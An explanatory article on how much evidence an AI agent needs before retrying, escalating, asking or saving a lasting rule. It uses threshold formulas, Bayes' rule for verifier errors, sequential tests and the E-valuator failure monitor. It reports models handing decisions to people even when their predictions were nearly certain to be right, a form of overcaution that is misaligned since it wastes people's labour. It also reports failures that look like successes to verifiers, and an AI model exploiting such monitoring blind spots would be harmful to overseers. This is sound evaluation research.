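# How Much Evidence an AI Agent Needs Before It Changes Its Behaviour or Learns from Feedback

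## What is an agent deciding when it changes course, and when is it justified?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. After an apparent failure, many agents adapt by trying again, handing the task to a stronger model, asking a person for help, or saving a note that will affect how they handle later tasks. The evidence for such a change is often poor, because the same agent can succeed and fail at the same task on different runs, and the software that grades its work makes mistakes. An evidence threshold is the probability, or strength of evidence, at which a change becomes better in expectation than carrying on. Medical researchers and designers of software assistants worked out how to calculate these thresholds decades before language-model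 agents existed, and the same calculations apply to agents.

### A coding task and its parts

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of an agent that must fix login code that lets someone in when the password field is empty. The agent reads the login files, edits one of them and runs the tests. The full record of its actions and observations is called its trajectory.

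When the agent stops, several checks are run on its work. One test tries to log in with an empty password and another with the password missing, and both attempts must fail. Other programs scan the code for known types of fault, and another check looks in the security log for a blocked login. A language model also grades the quality of the code against written criteria. Automatic checks like these are called verifiers, and a verifier that is a language model is called an automatic judge. The outcome is the recorded result of the run, usually success or failure.

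An agent's closing message may not match the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Passing tests can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a finished code change whose tests pass and whose reviewer has only a short list of edited lines to look at. The record may not show whether a second run would give the same result, or whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered.

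Suppose an automatic judge reads the agent's fix for the login flaw and rejects it. The agent can ignore the verdict or respond in one of six ways.

| Response | In the login task | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The agent discards its fix and writes another | Nothing beyond the cost |
| Switch model | A different model takes over the task | Nothing beyond the cost |
| Verify | The agent runs a second check before it believes the first | A result about this fix |
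| Ask | The agent puts the question to the owner of the code | An answer about this fix |
| Abstain | The agent stops and leaves the code as it was | An unsolved task |
| Make a lasting change | The agent saves a rule about empty passwords in its memory | The rule, on every later task that uses it |

Escalation means switching from a cheaper, weaker model to a more expensive, stronger one. Some writers also use the word for handing a decision to a person.

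The responses available to an agent depend on the situation. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates responses that continue the work, such as retrying or restoring an earlier state, from those that withhold it, such as halting. Retrying may be acceptable after a reversible error, but it may not be when the agent doesn't know whether a write to an outside system succeeded. For example, an agent that retries a payment without knowing whether the first attempt went through risks paying twice.

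### Changes that end with the task and changes that persist

The first five responses affect one task, while the sixth affects all later tasks. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between updates within an episode and improvements that carry over from one episode to the next.

The important thing about a change is how long it lasts, not which part of the system it affects. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes a method in which an agent meets a difficult input, trains briefly on one example it has generated for the purpose, answers, and then resets its weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour). That change to the model is temporary, while a one-line note in a memory file is a lasting change that leaves the model as it was.

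Lasting changes can bring large gains. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. In one set of conditions, the agent kept records of its earlier attempts in its context, the text a model reads before it acts. The best method of keeping these records raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Agents that relied on retained experience made fewer lookups, but they often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. Updating the weights is also risky, because an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on others.

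### Two ways to be wrong

An agent that changes without reason throws away a correct fix, spends time on another attempt, and may end up with something worse. If the change is lasting, the agent also carries a false lesson into later work. If the agent instead fails to change when it should, the login flaw stays open, or a bad habit keeps producing bad work.

Verifier errors can contribute to both mistakes. An agent may change course needlessly when the verifier rejects correct work (a false negative), and may miss a needed change when the verifier passes wrong work (a false positive). Anthropic reports an unusual false negative from a benchmark for customer-service agents. On a flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. The evaluation recorded this as a failure, so an agent that learned from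 the result would have learned to give worse service.

For a fixed body of evidence, requiring stronger proof before a change prevents some needless changes but also blocks some useful ones. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) manages this trade-off by limiting the share of runs going well that its method may harm. The method checks at several points in a run whether to intervene with a recovery step. It intervenes at the first point where the predicted probability of an error, the predicted probability of failure and the estimated benefit all meet their thresholds. To choose the thresholds, the researchers ruled out every setting that exceeded the harm limit, then picked the remaining setting with the largest net gain on runs that had received erroneous observations.

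If someone can estimate how much harm each of the two errors would do, they can calculate that kind of limit from the estimates.

### Deriving the threshold

Let G be the gain from a change that turns out to be right, compared with carrying on. Let L be the loss from a change that turns out to be wrong, again compared with carrying on. Let k be the cost of making the change at all, which the agent pays in both cases: computing time, delay, someone's attention. If p is the probability that the change is right, its expected value is

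pG − (1 − p)L − k.

This is greater than zero when p(G + L) is greater than L + k, so the agent should change when

p > (L + k) / (G + L).

If G = 10, L = 30 and k = 2, in any unit that suits the task, such as minutes or dollars, the threshold is 32/40, or 0.8. An agent that is 90% sure gains 9 − 3 − 2 = 4 on average by changing. An agent that is 70% sure loses 4 on average, so it should carry on even though it thinks the change is probably right. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point with the reverse case, in which a bank is right to refuse a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. The rule "change when failure is more likely than not" sets the threshold at 0.5, which is correct for G = 10 and k = 2 only if L = 6.

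The loss L is where reversibility enters. With G and k held at 10 and 2, the threshold moves as follows.

| Loss if the change is wrong (L) | Threshold | Example in the login task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | A second attempt on a separate copy, with the first fix kept |
| 10 | 0.60 | A rewrite that takes some work to undo |
| 30 | 0.80 | A rewrite that other people have already built on |
| 90 | 0.92 | Deletion of the only copy of the old login code |
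| 190 | 0.96 | A change to live accounts that locks customers out |

When the agent can return to where it was without damage, it risks only k, and weak evidence is enough. As the damage grows, the threshold approaches 1. If k is as large as G, the threshold reaches 1 whatever L is, and no amount of evidence justifies the change.

Under the formula, making a change last longer does not by itself raise the threshold, because persistence multiplies the gain and the loss equally. Ignoring k, suppose that 20 later tasks will use a saved rule, which helps by 1 unit per task if it is right and hurts by 1 unit per task if it is wrong. If nobody would ever notice a bad rule, G and L are both 20 and the threshold is 0.5, the same as for a single task. If someone would notice and delete it after the first task, L falls to 1 and the threshold to about 0.05. The threshold therefore rises when mistakes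 are harder to detect and undo. Persistence does raise the stakes of each decision, which can make further evidence worth gathering.

The formula is old. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived thresholds for a doctor who must choose between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating at once. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Substituting B = G − k and H = L + k gives the formula above.

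In the late 1990s, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied the idea to software that acts for its user. It described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz used the values of four outcomes (acting or not acting, when the user did or did not want help) to derive the probability above which the program should open the calendar unprompted. If the program can also ask the user, there are two thresholds: it does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. Asking suits the middle range because it is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one.

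*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model that must either act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a person. The paper treats the person's answer as correct, so an unnecessary handover wastes only labour. In the formula, L is 0, k is the labour cost and G is the cost of an error. The model should hand over when its chance of being wrong exceeds the labour cost divided by the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the threshold is a 25% chance of error.

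### What belongs in the costs

Computing cost is the most obvious part of k, but it may become the smallest as models get cheaper. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) analyses an agent whose plan breaks partway through, for example because an airline cancels a flight. The agent can patch the plan, make a new one or give up the goal. Tewari applies a penalty for each action that differs between the old plan and the revised one, because people may have approved the old plan and other agents may depend on it. Above a certain penalty, the agent should keep a patched plan even when a new plan would be strictly better. If planning is free, the only remaining reason to keep the old plan is that others depend on it.

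The amount of rechecking also depends on the plan's structure. When a random step breaks in a ten-step plan, the agent has to recheck one step if the steps are independent, and 5.5 on average if each step relies on the one before. These results are mathematical, and Tewari tested them with numerical checks and a rough comparison against one benchmark of travel-planning agents. They show what follows from a given amount of effort, but not how much effort a working system would need.

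G and L must also share a baseline. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a well-known bank loan dataset. Its published costs were 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two cases. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two costs for refusing should be equal. The 1 was a missed profit and the 5 was money lost, and they were measured from different baselines. For an agent, the safe baseline is the result of carrying on, with k counted once, separately from G and L.

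### From a verdict to a probability

The formula takes a probability, but a verifier usually gives only a verdict. Converting one to the other requires the verifier's sensitivity, which is the share of correct work it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong work it rejects. A "positive" result here is a pass, whereas in medicine it usually means that a problem was found. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses the same convention, counting rejected correct code as a false negative and accepted buggy code as a false positive.

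Suppose that the judge of the login fix has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It rejects the fix. How likely is it that the fix is wrong? The judge's error rates cannot answer this alone, because the answer also depends on how often the agent's work is wrong to begin with, which is the base rate. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(wrong, given "fail") = P(wrong) × specificity / [P(wrong) × specificity + P(correct) × (1 − sensitivity)].

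The rule is easier to follow with counts, so the table uses 1,000 tasks from an agent that usually succeeds 70% of the time and 1,000 from one that succeeds 95% of the time.

| | Agent succeeds 70% of the time | Agent succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong work | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong work that the judge rejects (80%) | 240 | 40 |
| Correct work | 700 | 950 |
| Correct work that the judge rejects (10%) | 70 | 95 |
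| All "fail" verdicts | 310 | 135 |
| Share of "fail" verdicts where the work is wrong | 0.77 | 0.30 |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but most of its rejections of the stronger agent's work are mistakes. So much of that work is correct that a 10% error rate produces more false alarms than there are real faults.

The calculation is shorter with odds. A "fail" verdict is eight times as likely for wrong work as for correct work (0.8 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by eight. Odds of 3 to 7 become 24 to 7, and odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19. Sequential tests, which add up evidence over many observations, also start from multiplying odds.

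Assume for now that a retry always repairs wrong work. With G = 10, L = 30 and k = 2, the threshold for retrying is 0.8. After a "fail" from the judge, the probability that the weaker agent's fix is wrong is 0.77, just short of the threshold, so the agent should keep the fix. With L = 10, the threshold drops to 0.6 and the same verdict justifies a retry. For the stronger agent the probability is 0.30, so it should retry only if it can keep the old fix as a fallback and risk almost nothing. With L at 30, a single "fail" from this judge justifies a change only for an agent that gets more than one task in three wrong.

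The assumption that a retry always works is optimistic. In the formula, p is the probability that the change is right, which requires that the work is wrong and that a retry would fix it. If a retry would fix half of the failures, the 0.77 falls to about 0.39. A full calculation would treat the other half as a third case, in which the agent loses k and perhaps nothing more.

Judges tested in practice can be weaker than the one in the example. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 code changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews (a specificity of 0.41) and accepted correct ones in all but 27 of 315 (a sensitivity of 0.91).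 Stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django changes that pass the ordinary ones. At that base rate, by Bayes' rule, a rejection from these reviewers has about a 49% chance of being right. The reviewers may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the wrong changes were deliberately hard cases and, for 32 of them, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the strict test checks.

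### Where the numbers come from

The threshold formula and Bayes' rule are exact, but someone has to supply their inputs, starting with the base rate. Anthropic notes that an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. An average over all coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how often the agent gets login code right. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, which applies if nothing else about the work has changed.

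An agent's underlying model often changes, and a judge's specificity may change with it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three automatic judges on the work of 35 coding agents. The more tasks an agent solved, the more likely the judges were to pass its failed attempts, relative to other agents' failures on the same tasks. The correlation averaged 0.82. This association across existing agents does not prove that improving one agent would change a judge's behaviour. But a stronger agent's failures may be harder to spot, which is reason enough to measure specificity again after a change of model.

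An agent can also use its own confidence as p, but that confidence needs checking against results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight language models' estimates of their own accuracy on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Shaikh (2026) proved in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that when an agent decides at the break-even probability, the average avoidable loss from such errors is at most the loss from a wrong answer multiplied by the average error in the estimate. If a wrong answer means a loss of 30 and the estimates are off by 0.1 on average, the avoidable loss is at most 3 per decision.

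Shaikh also simulated the worst case, in which failures look exactly like successes. When 30% of the failing cases showed the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also passed fewer tasks to the stronger model, 37% instead of 47%, because it handled those failing cases itself. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the agent has no signal that separates those failures from its successes.

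People differ in how bad they judge each outcome to be. Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the medical formula a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If a patient minds the harms of treatment twice as much, the disease must be twice as probable before treatment makes sense. Horvitz let LookOut's users enter their own values for each outcome, or skip the calculation and set the two thresholds directly. Organisations often make this decision through written policy. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists approval procedures, privacy and financial rules, and individual preferences about when an agent should ask before it proceeds.

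Even if nobody specifies how bad each outcome would be, the agent still acts at some threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and looked for the accuracy at which the model handed over half of its decisions. For one model this was 53%. Others handed over more than half even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

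## How can evidence be added up as it arrives?

In the login example, Bayes' rule turned a single verdict from the judge into a probability. More often, evidence arrives gradually, such as a score after every step of a run, or the result of one more task comparing an old prompt with a new one. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, which is easy to calculate, but it is harder to know when to stop collecting evidence. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every result, and acts as soon as it looks convincing, will act on chance far more often than the test's stated error rate suggests. Statisticians found a solution in the 1940s, and a more recent version treats evidence as money won in a betting game.

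### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new prompt changes how often an agent succeeds. The usual method is to run both the old and new prompts on a fixed number of tasks and calculate a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the prompts were equally good. If the developer concludes that the prompts differ whenever the p-value is below 0.05, they will be wrong 5% of the time when the prompts are equally good.

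That 5% applies only if the developer checks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. The measured difference between two equally good prompts varies by chance as results come in. If the developer checks after every ten tasks and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, each check adds another chance of mistaking that variation for a real difference.

In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson calculated how repeated looks at accumulating data raise the false alarm rate in medical trials. Ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Ten separate experiments would raise it to 40%, but the increase is smaller here because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. With no limit on the number of looks, the rate approaches 100%.

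*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows how repeated testing can raise the false alarm rate. It simulated surveys in which nothing affected people's choices and tested for an effect after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The ordinary test's false alarm rate rose far above 5%, while the rate for a test designed for continuous checking stayed below 5%.

One remedy is to plan the number of looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. McPherson found that a significance threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) favour planned looks for companies that test product changes, because those companies must decide by a fixed date and open-ended methods have no end date. An agent with a fixed budget of runs is in a similar position. If the number of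 looks isn't known in advance, the test has to stay valid at every look.

### Wald's test

QuantEcon's online economics lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts the wartime problem that led to the first such test. The US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard method required a fixed number of rounds, such as 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. Friedman and a colleague could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

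In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) defined a test in which, after every observation, the tester accepts the starting hypothesis, rejects it, or makes another observation. His sequential probability ratio test compares two exact hypotheses using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. The ratio starts at 1, and each independent result multiplies it by that result's own likelihood ratio.

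For example, an operator might suspect that an update has lowered an agent's success rate from 70% to 50%. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each success multiplies it by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The operator concludes that the agent has got worse if the ratio rises to an upper boundary A, concludes that it has not if the ratio falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise runs another task.

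The boundaries depend on two error rates that the operator chooses. The first, α, is the probability of seeing a decline that did not happen, and the second, β, is the probability of missing a real one. Any series of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least A times as likely under a real decline as under no decline. The total probability of ending there must therefore also be at least A times as large, which means that 1 − β ≥ Aα. The same reasoning at the lower boundary gives β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald set the boundaries at these limits:

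A ≈ (1 − β)/α and B ≈ β/(1 − α).

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the boundaries are 18 and about 0.105. Six straight failures reach the upper boundary, and seven straight successes reach the lower one. Mixed results take longer. By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 27 runs on average if the decline is real and 24 if it is not. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 49. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average, under either hypothesis.

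The boundaries are approximate because the ratio moves in jumps and usually lands beyond a boundary. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the two actual error rates never add up to more than α + β, but one of them can exceed its own target. In the example, the false alarm rate could be as high as 5.6%. Boundaries of 1/α and β, here 20 and 0.10, keep both rates within their targets but require a few more observations. The overshoot often pushes the error rates below their targets. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests with Wald's approximate boundaries and targets of 5% and 10%, and the actual error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%. The observations in that simulation were so informative that the tests ended after an average of 1.59 observations.

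The main weakness for agents is that the operator has to specify the size of the decline in advance. If the true success rate fell to 60%, halfway between the two hypotheses, the ratio would barely move on average, so the test would take longer and could end at either boundary.

### Evidence as winnings

If the developer only wants to know whether the new prompt is better at all, they can drop the lower boundary and treat the ratio as the winnings from a series of bets.

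The developer runs both prompts on the same tasks and ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail, since these don't show which prompt is better. A win is a task that only the new prompt solves, and a loss is a task that only the old one solves. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction λ of the current wealth on each remaining task being a win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses this game to decide which changes an agent should keep when it edits its own prompt.

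If the new prompt is no better, wins are at most as likely as losses, and no bet can be expected to make money. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a wealth starting at 1 ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For example, if 1,000 people each start a fair game with a wealth of 1 and stop if they reach 20, their total wealth stays at 1,000 on average. Everyone who reached 20 holds at least that much, so on average there can be no more than 50 of them, or 5%.

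The argument holds however long people play and however often they count their money. A running score with this property is called an e-process. It is never negative, and if there is no effect, its expected value is at most 1 whenever someone chooses to stop. The developer can check the score after every comparison, stop early, or add tasks that were not in the original plan, as long as they set each stake before seeing the result. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes p-values that give the same protection to companies comparing two versions of a web page, because they stay valid under constant monitoring.

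With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the wealth has to reach 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. A single loss along the way raises the requirement to ten wins, because a loss halves the wealth and recovering from it takes almost two wins.

For a longer series, the useful quantity is the average growth in the logarithm of the wealth:

p × ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − λ),

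where p is now the true win rate. At a win rate of 70% and λ = 0.5, the growth is 0.076 per comparison. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the wealth needs roughly 39 informative comparisons to reach 20. At 60% the growth is −0.034, and the wealth typically shrinks by about 3% per comparison even though the new prompt really is better. (The arithmetic mean of the wealth still rises, but only because a few lucky series become very rich.) With this stake, any win rate below about 63% loses in the long run.

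A test with a smaller stake can detect a smaller gain. Wealth grows fastest when the stake is λ = 2p − 1, where p is the win rate, so a win rate of 60% gives a stake of 0.2. The table shows the approximate number of informative comparisons needed to reach a wealth of 20.

| True win rate | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | Best stake for that win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 30 | 16 (λ = 0.6) |
| 70% | 39 | 49 | 36 (λ = 0.4) |
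| 60% | Wealth shrinks | 149 | 149 (λ = 0.2) |
| 55% | Wealth shrinks | Wealth shrinks | 598 (λ = 0.1) |

If the better prompt's win rate is half as far above 50%, the test takes about four times as long. These figures count only the tasks on which the two prompts get different results. If the prompts tie on 80% of tasks, getting 39 informative comparisons takes about 200 tasks, each run once with each prompt.

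The game with a fixed stake is equivalent to Wald's test. With a stake of 0.5, a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. These are the likelihood ratios for a win rate of 75% against one of 50%, since 0.75/0.5 is 1.5 and 0.25/0.5 is 0.5. Choosing a stake therefore means guessing the size of the gain. A bad guess makes the test slow or unable to detect a real gain, but it does not raise the false alarm rate.

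The probability that the new prompt is better depends on the base rate as well as the wealth, as it did with the judge's verdict. Suppose that one in ten new prompts wins 75% of informative comparisons and the rest make no difference. The odds start at 1 to 9, and a wealth of 20, which corresponds to the conventional 5% level, raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of 0.69 rather than 0.95. If the developer needs a probability of 0.8 to make the change, the wealth has to reach 36. If the developer can undo the change with no loss and needs a probability of only 0.2, the wealth has to reach 2.25, which takes two straight wins.

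### Detecting a failing run before it ends

The same method can work within a single run. Some verifiers score an agent's work after every step, and an operator may want to stop a run as soon as it looks likely to fail. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns such scores into a stopping rule with a limit on false alarms, which are flags on runs that would have succeeded.

The obvious alternative of flagging a run when the verifier puts its chance of success below a fixed threshold can flag far more successful runs than intended, even if the verifier's probabilities are accurate. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Among 100,000 runs, 495 of the low-scoring runs and 500 of the high-scoring runs succeed. An operator who flags every run with a score below 1%, expecting to flag 1% of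 the successful runs, flags 495 of the 995.

E-valuator instead compares the whole series of scores so far with the scores of earlier runs. After step t it calculates the density ratio

M = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

where S₁ to Sₜ are the scores, p₀ describes how scores are distributed in failed runs, and p₁ describes the same for successful runs. A ratio of 6 means that the series is six times as typical of failure as of success. If the run is going to succeed, the ratio behaves like wealth in a fair game. If the run is going to fail, no other e-process grows faster on average, measured in logarithms. The scores do not have to be independent of each other, because the ratio treats them as one series.

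Nobody knows the two distributions exactly, so the method estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. It uses half of these runs to train a simple statistical model for each step. Each model predicts from the scores so far whether the run will fail. The method then removes the base rate from the prediction by multiplying the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of success. For example, if 60% of runs succeed and the model gives the current run an 80% chance of failing, the ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

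With the exact ratio, Ville's inequality would guarantee a false alarm rate of at most α for a cut-off of 1/α. An estimated ratio does not have that guarantee, so the method sets the cut-off from the other half of the past runs. It records the highest ratio that each successful run in that half reached, and sets the cut-off above 95% of these peaks. A run is flagged only if its peak exceeds the cut-off, so this gives a false alarm rate of 5% over the whole run, however many steps it has.

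Because the sample is limited, the method adds a margin. It picks a cut-off high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a share α of future successful runs will exceed it. The highest cut-off it can pick is the largest peak in the sample. The largest of n peaks falls short of the true 95% point with a probability of up to 0.95ⁿ, and this must be no more than δ. In general,

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

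For α = δ = 0.05 the formula gives 58.4, so the method needs 59 successful runs. With fewer, it sets the cut-off at infinity and never flags anything. Only successes in the second half of the past runs count, so an agent that succeeds half the time needs about 236 past runs with known outcomes. The overall false alarm rate can be as high as α + δ, which is 10% here. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to nine tenths of the target rate and δ to one tenth, so that the sum equalled the target. For an overall limit of 5%, that split raises the minimum from 59 to 116 successful runs.

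### What E-valuator caught

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of other questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were two tool-using systems and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, asked for a probability of success after each tool call, or a smaller model trained to score reasoning steps. Both verifiers were weak, with a 59% to 70% chance of scoring a random successful run above a random failed one, compared with 50% for guessing.

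For the main results, the researchers calibrated on 20% of the runs, tested on the rest, and repeated this over 50 random splits. E-valuator kept the false alarm rate within the chosen limit on all six datasets, and it caught at least as many failures as any other method that did so. The table shows four methods on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, which is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of failure.

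| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Effect of a flag on the odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% | × 1.4 |
| Estimated ratio, cut-off from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% | × 2.0 |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% | × 2.5 |
| Verifier's score, calibrated cut-off | 12% | 36% | × 3.0 |

Treating an estimated ratio as exact can push the false alarm rate above the limit, as it does slightly in the second row. A flag from E-valuator is still modest evidence. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, a flag raises the probability of failure from 0.30 to 0.52. This is enough to justify a second attempt if that attempt is likely to work and the first is kept as a fallback, but not enough to justify discarding work that would be hard to replace.

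Early stopping also loses some correct answers. On MATH, with the limit at 30%, E-valuator flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with 6.8 or more for the other methods. In a separate comparison of accuracy and token use on the same problems, it used 84% of the original tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, which means it saved about a sixth of the computing but lost about a seventh of the correct answers. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. E-valuator therefore did better than they did, but using it is worthwhile only if computing is expensive relative to the value of a correct answer, or if the saved computing is used for new attempts that succeed.

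The limit on false alarms holds only if successful runs in deployment resemble those in the calibration sample. A new model may explore more before it settles on an answer, so its successful runs start with low scores. Harder tasks may need more steps, and each extra step gives the ratio another chance to cross the cut-off. In both cases the old cut-off could flag far more than a share α of successful runs. The method would not reveal this, and stopping a run also hides whether it would have succeeded. An operator can measure the real false alarm rate by letting a random sample of flagged runs finish, and should calibrate again after changing the model, the verifier or the type of task. The betting game for prompts needs no calibration sample, because its only assumption about a useless change is that wins are no more likely than losses.

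Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the runs that succeed. A rule that never flags anything has a false alarm rate of zero, but it misses every failure. On HotpotQA, the verifier's score with a calibrated cut-off kept false alarms well within the 40% limit but missed 64% of the failures. The number of failures a method catches depends on how much their scores differ from those of successes. If the two distributions are identical, as they were for some of the failures in Shaikh's simulation, no rule based on the scores can do better than guessing.

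An operator who worries more about missed failures can swap the two hypotheses and calibrate on failed runs. The guarantee then limits the share of failures that go undetected, but not the rate of false alarms.

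## How much does a single success or failure show?

Wald's test and the betting game both treat a run as a chance event with a fixed probability of success. Real agents behave much like this. An unchanged agent can fail a task and then solve it on the next run, so a single result is weak evidence that an agent has got better or worse. It can be much stronger evidence about the task, because many agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

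### Identical runs, different results

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which a fix counts as working if it passes unit tests. They made 12 agents by combining three models, two scaffolds (programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. They ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

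Across ten runs of each agent, the gap between the best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. One agent averaged 31.4%, with single-run scores from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who ran that agent once before a prompt change and once after could see a 3-point gain even if the change had no effect. The difference between runs can be larger on a single task. Jarmak saw one configuration of an agent beat another by 0.300 on one task, but both scored 0.800 in each of three more runs.

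Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, but identical runs can still give different results because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is most probable. Scores at temperature 0 varied about as much as at the usual settings. Lowering the temperature can also change an agent's performance. For example, the agent that averaged 31.4% fell to 20.4% at temperature 0.

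Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. In one example at temperature 0, the open model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to part of Django. Two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one went on to "search" for the code and the other to "check" it. The first looked in only one file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

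Newer models' results also vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up programs, ran eight agents three times each. The standard deviation of an agent's overall score was between 0.6 and 3.9 points, while its reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. The same agents still came first, second and last in every round, and only agents with similar scores swapped places.

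### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. For example, with three successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92, and pass^5 is 0. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

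Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview that solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because the agent's chance of success differs greatly between tasks.

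Stronger agents show the same pattern. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing security flaws. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, none on 68, and one to three on 44. The table shows what the result of one attempt implies about the other three, calculated from the published totals.

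| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one attempt | 64% | 67% | 64% |
| After one success, chance that the other three all succeed | 86% | 79% | 26% |
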